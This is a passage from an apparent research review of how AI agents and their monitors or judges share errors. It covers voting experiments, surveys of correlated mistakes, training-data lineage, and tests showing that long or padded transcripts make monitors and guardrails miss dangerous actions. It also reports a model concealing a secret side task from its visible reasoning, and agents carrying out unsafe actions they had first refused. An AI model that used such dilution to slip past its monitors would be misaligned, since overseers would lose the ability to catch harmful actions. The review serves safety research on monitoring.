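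Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The vote never failed in 11,844 groups (68%), while 56% of single versions never failed.

The mean exaggerates the benefit of voting, though, because the worst program produced more than half of all the single-version failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. So voting removed the isolated faults almost completely, but it removed almost nothing where two members of a group shared the common fault. This is why the agents gained less from voting than the students had, even though the agents' programs were better overall.

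### How much of the possible gain voting realises

Both experiments used a single specification with an unusual structure. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a much broader set of 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, as well as solutions that couldn't pass three basic tests.

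They wanted to separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the programs, since a group of excellent programs will do well whether or not voting adds anything. Their measure is redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain possible under independence that voting actually realises:

Redundancy effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

R_vote is how often a voting group passes every test for a problem, and R_single is the average for its members on their own. R_independent is what R_vote would be if the members failed independently at their individual rates. If single programs succeed 80% of the time, independence would raise this to 90%, and voting actually raises it to 84%, then voting achieves 4 of the possible 10 percentage points, an effectiveness of 0.4. For an overall figure, Nogueira and colleagues divided the sum of all the groups' actual gains by the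 sum of their possible gains.

Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose only slightly, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Effectiveness was 0.44 for both group sizes when the programs came from different models, but only 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five when they all came from the same model. Mixing programming languages helped less, and mixing prompt styles hardly helped at all.

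The independence calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, which would arise between any two programmers. But the tests were no harder for groups from one model than for mixed groups, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.44 is better evidence of a disadvantage of shared lineage. The comparison is imperfect, because strong models had more solutions left after the filtering and so supplied a disproportionate number of the single-model groups.

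The programs' failures overlapped more under difficult conditions. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the figure was 72%, and the average strength of the association rose by about two-thirds. Failures became even more closely associated among solutions from the same model. The same stress can thus make programs less reliable and less diverse, so a joint failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to the rate on difficult ones.

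Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. These programs relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values in it were arranged.

Both 2026 studies found that voting beats a program picked at random, and that joint failures are much more common than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Their conclusions seem to conflict because they compared voting with different baselines. Ron and colleagues compared it with having no redundancy, and call N-version programming with coding agents a useful engineering strategy. Nogueira and colleagues compared it with ideal redundancy, and conclude that current models fall short of the independence N-version programming needs.

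The redundancy effectiveness of the radar programs is similar to their figure. If success means handling all million inputs without failure, 56% of single versions and 68% of groups of three succeeded. Ron and colleagues' published failure counts imply that about 89% of groups would have succeeded if the versions had failed independently. Voting therefore gained about 12 of a possible 33 percentage points, an effectiveness of a little under 0.4.

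Voting also looks less attractive when compared with the best single program. In the contest problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 by itself, and no combination of models did better. Among the radar programs, 27 made no errors on the million inputs. A developer who knew which program was best could use it alone, so voting is more useful to someone who can't tell the good versions from the bad. Ron and colleagues needed a reference program and a million tests to tell them apart.

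The contest problems had precise specifications with a single correct behaviour, so ambiguity can't explain most of the failures the programs shared. Ambiguity is an additional cause of shared failures, and it may matter more for monitors than for contest programs.

### From voting programs to monitors

A monitor judges an action instead of voting on the answer. The most similar older design is a pair of programs that respond safely when they disagree. In the 1980s, two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red whenever their results differed. Airbus flight controls, as Bishop describes them, use one computer to monitor another. If the two disagree by more than a set margin, both shut down and another pair takes over. Such a pair is dangerous only if both programs are wrong together. Bishop estimates that it can carry as little as a third of the risk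 of three programs that vote, though it stops more often.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because both programs in such a pair calculate the same thing, while an agent and its monitor have different tasks, which may be hard on different inputs. The experiments therefore don't measure how often an agent and its monitor will fail together, and an effectiveness of 0.44 can't be used as an estimate for them.

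The written specification is a closer match. A company may well include the same written policy on what its agent is allowed to do in the instructions for both the agent and the monitor. Suppose the policy lets the agent delete branches that are "no longer in use". A colleague on leave hasn't touched her branch for a month but will need it when she returns. If the agent takes "in use" to mean "changed recently", it will try to delete the branch. A monitor that reads the phrase the same way will allow the deletion, even if it reasons carefully and the transcript is short.

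An ambiguity causes a joint failure only if both systems resolve it in the same wrong way. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to protect a nuclear reactor. According to Bishop, all the faults found when the finished programs ran side by side came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of the seven faults affected only one program, because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently, and comparing outputs exposed them. Two models of the same lineage may be more likely than teams in different countries to interpret an ambiguity the same way. That would fit the behaviour of Anthropic's monitor, which often interpreted a user's permissions as loosely as its agent did, but these experiments did not test this possibility.

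Two programs are also less likely to fail together if their errors go in opposite directions. In a follow-up to the reactor project, some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure because one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always produced a wrong 0. This is an example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had described. A developer could aim for the same effect by telling the monitor to block any action that the policy doesn't clearly allow. An agent that deletes too readily will seldom make the same mistake as a monitor that refuses too readily, but the developer will have to accept more false alarms.

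That instruction wouldn't help if the policy clearly permitted something harmful. Bishop gave a similar warning about software diversity, which can produce several programs that all conform closely to the wrong specification. He was uncertain about the value of writing a second specification, since the two might not be equivalent. That is a serious drawback for programs that must agree on every output. It may matter less for a monitor, which never needs to reproduce the agent's answer and could work from a separate list of harms to prevent.

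Ordinary testing tends to miss faults that come from the specification. In another experiment with reactor software, known as KFK, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. A developer who writes a monitor's test cases from the shared policy faces the same problem. If the developer also takes "in use" to mean "changed recently", the test set will label the deletion of the absent colleague's branch as harmless, and a monitor that allows the deletion will be scored as correct.

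## Surveys of shared errors and shared lineage

Voting among programs written by language models helped less when one model wrote them all than when several models did. Exam-style questions allow a much broader comparison, because public leaderboards record the answers hundreds of models gave to the same questions.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One covers 349 models and 12,032 questions from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The other covers 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford University. Two good models agree on many questions because both are right, so the survey measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

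Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. When both models were wrong, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random choice would give 13% agreement, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

Pairs of models with a common origin agreed more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and a shared base architecture added about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two strong models from different companies could therefore share more of their remaining mistakes than two mediocre models from the same company.

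### How shared errors inflate a judge's marks

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. The survey tested a simple version of this, in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge gives the model credit for the 55 and for any question where both chose the same wrong option. If that happens on 60% of the 15, the model gains 9 undeserved marks. It loses 5 marks for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong, so it scores 64 instead of 60. If the wrong answers had matched only by chance, on 5 of the 15 questions, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

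A model that is better than its judge has the opposite problem, because the judge marks some of its correct answers wrong. If the model gets 90 questions right but the judge accepts only 75 of those answers, a few shared mistakes that the judge marks correct won't make up the difference. The judges in the survey consistently overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. A monitor that misreads an instruction the same way its agent did makes the same kind of error as an overgenerous judge.

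### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Counting matching wrong answers ignores how confident each model was. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* introduced a measure that includes confidence, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models' answers match if each model samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would match, either because both are right or because they happen to make the same mistake. CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 for models that always agree.

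Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. Their chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.52. In a test of 100 questions, both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. They choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20, so their observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. If they had never chosen the same wrong option on those 20 questions, CAPA would be about 0.17.

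When models are nearly undecided, their top answers can differ even though their probabilities are almost identical. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, CAPA counts their agreement as nearly one half. Comparing only their top answers would count it as zero.

The study tested nine judges on 39 models, using CAPA to measure how similar each model was to the judge. Each model answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate the model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key. The average correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge was 0.84.

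Part of that correlation doesn't reflect bias, because more accurate models give answers more like a capable judge's and should also score higher. After the study controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

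The study also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Excluding pairs from the same developer removes the most obvious shared lineage but not all shared lineage.

### Forecasts, software labels and estimates

Later studies moved beyond multiple-choice questions, though their headline figures need careful reading. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from a forecasting website. The models come from three developers, but their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

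An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All the models' errors on a question include the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Forecasters who picked probabilities between 0 and 1 at random would have errors correlated at 0.75 if half of the events happened. All three models also overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness than the correlation.

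In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) had five small models label about 65,000 Linux software packages by whether they involve cryptography. They estimated that the five were worth about 1.6 independent models. But they calculated this from the models' votes rather than their errors, so five perfect models, which would always agree, would count as one. On 390 packages that the researchers labelled by hand, the majority vote was right 73% of the time and the best single model 76%. After they improved the prompts, the vote matched the best model's accuracy of 85%.

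In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked fifteen open models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated, and measured each error in powers of ten. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

The true value is used to calculate every error here too, and all fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič, unlike Spiro, checked how much this mattered. After they removed the trend, the correlation between different models' average errors on each question was still between 0.60 and 0.69.

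Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7% in the typical case. The error would have fallen by at least 74% if the model's answers to each question had been too high as often as too low. Letting the models discuss their answers for three rounds reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

### Current models

Most models in these surveys predate 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models as judges that choose the better of two responses. The test used 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a general test, and 300 from a safety dataset.

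| Judges | General accuracy | Error correlation | Safety accuracy | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On the general pairs, the three models in the last row made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average member. Adding the five small models to the six stronger ones raised the majority's accuracy on safety pairs from 67% to 71%. But on general pairs, this mixed group did slightly worse than a vote among only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

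Correlations between pairs also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the excess matters to a developer who plans to add several monitors.

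Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because in a large group some model is likely to guess the right option. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, no model gave the right answer to 12.7% of them.

### Bad labels and hard questions

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which will look like a joint failure that never happened. If a question is very hard or has a tempting wrong option, even unrelated models may get it wrong in the same way. When an agent and its monitor both fail on a hard case, the joint failure is real, and buying the monitor from a different developer may not prevent it.

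Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their labels at random, and the average correlation among their small open models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

That second check is less reassuring for the strongest judges, because labelling errors could account for a much larger share of their few apparent mistakes. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three judges really erred on one pair in thirty, independently of each other, they would appear to be 92% accurate and to have an error correlation of 0.56. Those are the figures for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the general pairs. About a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to explain their results on the safety pairs. That is a lot,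 though perhaps not impossible when the labels record which of two responses is preferable.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) showed how to prove some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

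Difficulty is harder to rule out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that it didn't control for difficulty. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the small models' mistakes, and the correlation among the stronger models barely changed on the general pairs. But the small models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with the stronger models' errors, so they are a poor measure of which questions are hard for the stronger models.

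In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each example, and Kohli grouped the examples by how much those people disagreed, as a measure of difficulty. If the models' errors had been independent within each group, a majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. It was actually 72% accurate, and this measure of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with finer groups.

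By the effective-number formula, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes across three sets of examples, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for the people. The comparison somewhat favours the people because their majority defines the correct answer. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes came from seeing a contradiction where most people saw none, which may partly reflect a different understanding of the task.

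In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated chance agreement separately for each question to account for tempting wrong answers. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to predict how often a given pair would make the same error. If nearly every model chooses the same wrong option, two models' agreement on it counts little toward their measured similarity. Some pairs still shared more errors than others, and pairs that responded more similarly to unrelated prompts tended to share more errors. The method explains differences between pairs but deliberately excludes any weakness that all the models share.

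### How much another developer helps

Buying a monitor from a different developer to avoid shared lineage seems to bring only a modest benefit. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones. In the general test by Hossain and colleagues, judges from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models.

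Even a clear fall in the correlation between models' errors may prevent few joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims using probes, simple classifiers that run on a model's internal activity instead of its text. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

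The covariance identity explains why. Suppose two checkers each accept 25% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 13.0% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 11.1%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but improving each checker so that it accepts only 20% of false claims reduces the share to 9.8%.

### From answering questions to checking actions

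These surveys mostly compare models that do the same job, so they leave out any advantage a monitor gains from its different role and the risk that a plausible proposal from the agent leads the monitor to make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

Question-answering tests are most relevant when the danger depends on a false belief. If an agent and its monitor both wrongly think a command affects only local files, the monitor will probably approve it. But an agent can also do harm while knowing the relevant facts, for example by ignoring a restriction to finish its task. In such cases, testing knowledge helps little in predicting whether the monitor will object.

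The judging experiments come closer to monitoring, especially the one with safety pairs. Even there, the judge had to choose between two responses, while a monitor sees a single action and can hold it. None of these studies measures a conditional miss rate, because none collects an agent's own misbehaviour and checks how much of it a monitor catches. They also use short questions under conditions that hardly vary, so they mainly measure the overlap in errors that remains within one condition and provide little evidence about stressors that make both systems worse.

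### Lineage that spreads through training data

Developers often train one model to imitate another's outputs because this is a cheap way to build a capable small model. A company could buy its agent and its monitor from different suppliers without knowing that one supplier had trained its model on outputs from the other supplier's model.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged contests between the students. For each pair of students, the researchers measured how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate across the pair's two teachers, as a percentage of that average. A student that won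 60% of contests with its own teacher and 40% with the other would average 50% and score 20%.

The bias isn't universal. With students based on a Mistral model, the average score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. But the bias can persist through another generation. When the first students wrote the training data for new ones, the original teachers still favoured the students descended from them, with scores of 19% to 22%. The score was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o.

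The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style or their formatting roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, so style explains much of the bias. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Preferring a familiar style is different from missing a dangerous command, but a monitor may also have to interpret whether a user's loose request permits an action, and it may be more open to this bias there than on a question of fact.

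Traits can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original experiment on open models. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering the lists, they trained a student on 10,000 of them. In many cases, the student named that animal as its favourite more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers did.

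The effect was sometimes very large. With a politician instead of an animal, one Qwen student named its teacher's favourite in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the ordinary student. For one animal, a classifier trained to tell the two teachers' number lists apart did little better than chance, so an inspector would be unlikely to spot the trait in the data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to pass on in clusters, which suggests that a student can acquire traits beyond the one its developer might think to test for.

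It isn't clear how much of this happens in ordinary development. A Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students named their teacher's animal less often. The teacher and student also started as the same model, so the experiment doesn't show that traits pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappears when developers retrain all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA. There is better evidence that models come to share a weakness through ordinary imitation, in which the student learns the teacher's visible habits.

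A buyer who suspects that two models share an origin can test for it by comparing their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a suspicious pair on HELM, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the paper identifies no published connection between them.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained separately, but the test requires both models' weights and can't distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only query access, which sends both models varied prompts and checks whether their outputs match more often than those of unrelated control models. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance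 via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also works without the suspected copy's weights, but it requires the original model's training data and is fairly resource-intensive.

Passing such a test wouldn't show that two models fail independently. Models with no direct connection can learn the same mistakes from the same public text, and the strong models from rival developers in these surveys shared many errors. Tieman and Markou compare models' behaviour instead of their ancestry. They measured how much better two models' responses to everyday prompts compress together than apart, after adjusting for the length of the responses and the characters they contain. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. They haven't yet tried the method on agents that use tools.

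## Controlled tests with long contexts

Controlled tests deliberately make conditions worse, unlike the surveys of shared errors. Context length is easy to vary because researchers can add harmless text to a task without changing anything else. Most of these experiments test either the agent or the monitor, not both.

### What length does to the agent

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent has to call several tools in the right order. Some tasks are harmful, such as those involving fraud, and others are harmless. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that a drop in performance would reflect length and not difficulty. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which in the main test were random tokens placed after the task description.

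GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast got much worse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and scored zero at 200,000, a tenth of its advertised context window. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper gives two different figures for Grok's drop. In the abstract, the rate falls to about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but in the results section it falls to half its original level, which would be about 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high at every length.

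Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast refused less often but could hardly complete any tasks, including harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.1's score on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding.

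AgentHarm doesn't measure accidental harm from harmless requests. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a repository may lose track of its instructions and delete the wrong branch. A falling score on AgentHarm's harmful tasks is therefore no evidence that long sessions are safe.

The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano performed best when the padding was unrelated fiction and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks. Padding hurt performance less when it came before the task description than when it came after and separated the instructions from the work. Two sessions with the same number of tokens can therefore stress an agent by very different amounts.

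Studies of sessions that grew through ordinary tool use or conversation, which are more realistic than random tokens, have found similar results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) examined models that take in images as well as text, using only requests that the same model had refused when it had no tools. The more tool calls a model made, the more often it failed to refuse. Repeating the original request just before the final decision made refusals more frequent, which suggests that the request had lost influence as the session grew.

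*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated conversations to a depth of 101. Nearly all the assistants' responses were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by depth 11, and the share continued to fall. After a depth of 30 to 40, the simulated users' messages became less harmful, but the assistants' responses didn't recover. The earlier conversation probably contributed to this, though the study doesn't show that it was the only cause.

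Stronger models seem to stay safer in long contexts. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested agents on long tasks and found that some refused an unsafe action at first but carried it out later. This was rare among the strongest models and much more common among weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest overall rate of unsafe completions, at 2%.

### What length does to a monitor

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger point out that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier tests of monitors rarely used more than 100,000. They took transcripts from MonitorBench, a benchmark in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous, and put 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work in front of them. In another test, they inserted more obvious dangerous actions into transcripts that had contained none. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each transcript and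 gave a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

The three models missed the subtle actions 2 to 30 times more often after the 800,000 tokens than in the original transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a monitor whose rate rose thirtyfold must have missed at most 3.3% of the actions in the original transcripts. A developer who tested that monitor only on short transcripts would have thought it excellent.

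Monitors did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, the detection rate fell to 5% when the monitor answered without reasoning first. Opus 4.6 was much more resistant with extended reasoning, but it also missed more in long transcripts than in short ones. Even when the actions were obvious, none of the three models caught all of them in long transcripts.

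These results come from joined transcripts, whereas a real session has a continuous thread that might help or mislead a monitor. Martin and Roger also didn't measure false alarms precisely, so their figures are better for comparing one model across transcript lengths than for ranking the models. Each dangerous action took up only a short stretch of the transcript, and harm spread over a whole session could be harder to detect.

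Length doesn't weaken every monitor. Five of the seven in *The Oversight Gap* held steady or improved by up to 9 points.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that longer runs can make misbehaviour easier to detect. The study used a version of the Kimi-K2.6 model whose visible reasoning sometimes left out a secret side task. When the model completed that task, it was generally less successful at concealing it in longer runs, because it took more steps and so had more chances to give itself away. In Martin and Roger's experiment, by contrast, the amount of dangerous activity stayed the same and only the harmless text around it grew.

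### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless text to a transcript makes it longer and reduces the proportion that is dangerous. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, designed an experiment to separate these two effects in guardrails. They tested 13 guardrails, two of them at both strict and loose settings, for a total of 15 configurations. Each test text was a safe or unsafe passage surrounded by Wikipedia extracts, with a total length of 256 to 32,768 words.

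Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe texts that a guardrail flags, and safe recall is the share of safe texts that it passes. The last column of the table shows how often a guardrail failed to give a readable verdict on the longest texts.

| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words | No readable verdict |
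|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 69% | 81% | 80% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% | 67% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 85% | 95% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 84% | 57% | 40% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73% | 44% | 23% | 87% | 88% | |

Mean unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points, so the miss rate rose from 27% to 77%. A few configurations recovered slightly at the longest lengths, but all 15 ended well below where they had started. Mean safe recall changed by only 1.3 points because two opposite trends largely offset each other. It rose by about 8 points on average in eleven configurations, because they were calling almost everything safe. It fell in the other four, which often failed to give a readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted each such failure as an error.

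To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers made a second set of equally long texts by repeating an unsafe passage instead of adding harmless filler. Unsafe recall fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest of these texts, compared with 51 points for texts with Wikipedia filler. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the decline. The 18 points may understate the effect of length, though, because a guardrail that misses one copy of the passage can still catch another.

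Recall also fell with filler from sources other than Wikipedia. For six of the guardrails, the drop was 41 points with text from real conversations and 35 points with computer code. Filler on the same subject as the unsafe passage reduced recall slightly less than unrelated filler did.

### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six guardrails to find out how dilution changes a verdict. At each step, a language model assigns every token it has read a weight that determines how much the token contributes to the next output. These weights, called attention, add up to 1, so any attention the filler gains must come from other text. Just before the verdict, the unsafe passage in the longest texts received a fifth to a third of the attention it had received in the shortest ones.

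The guardrail converts what it has gathered into one score for the verdict "unsafe" and another for "safe", and the higher score wins:

Margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

As attention to the unsafe passage fell, the average margin shrank in all six guardrails. A guardrail passes the text once the margin drops below zero. With repeated unsafe passages, attention didn't fall and the margin didn't shrink systematically. Across guardrails and lengths, attention correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin correlated with recall at 0.83, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

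Correlations can't establish the cause, so Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of filler directly. Hiding the filler from the guardrails raised recall on long texts from 48% to 70%. The guardrails still flagged 24% of the texts when given only a piece of filler as short as the unsafe passage, so some of the remaining detections in long texts may not come from recognising that passage.

Attention comes from many components called heads, and a small number of them are largely responsible for finding unsafe passages. Multiplying those heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by only 6 points, and doing the same to randomly chosen heads didn't raise it at all. Diluted attention in these heads therefore contributes to the misses, but it explains much less than the full effect of the filler.

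### A guardrail that compares long prompts with short examples

Long text can also defeat a guardrail because its reference examples are too short. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studies a guardrail that needs no training of its own. kNNGuard compares a language model's internal state after reading a prompt with its states after reading 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable examples, then classifies the prompt using the labels of the nearest examples. It can also use a separate, smaller model to compare the prompts' text.

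Ronchetti measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect guardrail scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For harmful content, the comparison of internal states scored 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000. For answers that contradict a source document, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.56.

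Part of the reason is that a model's internal state changes with length, so a long harmless prompt may not resemble any of the short examples. The final state also summarises the whole prompt, so a single bad sentence has less effect on it. The smaller model also reads only the first 256 tokens. That limit mattered little in content moderation because the harmful subject usually appeared throughout the prompt. In the document task, the question and answer came after the source document, so the smaller model did not reach them in any of the long prompts.

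Ronchetti used prompts that were already long instead of padding short ones. They may therefore differ from the short prompts in subject and difficulty, so the drop in AUROC can't be attributed to length alone.

### When harmless runs look suspicious

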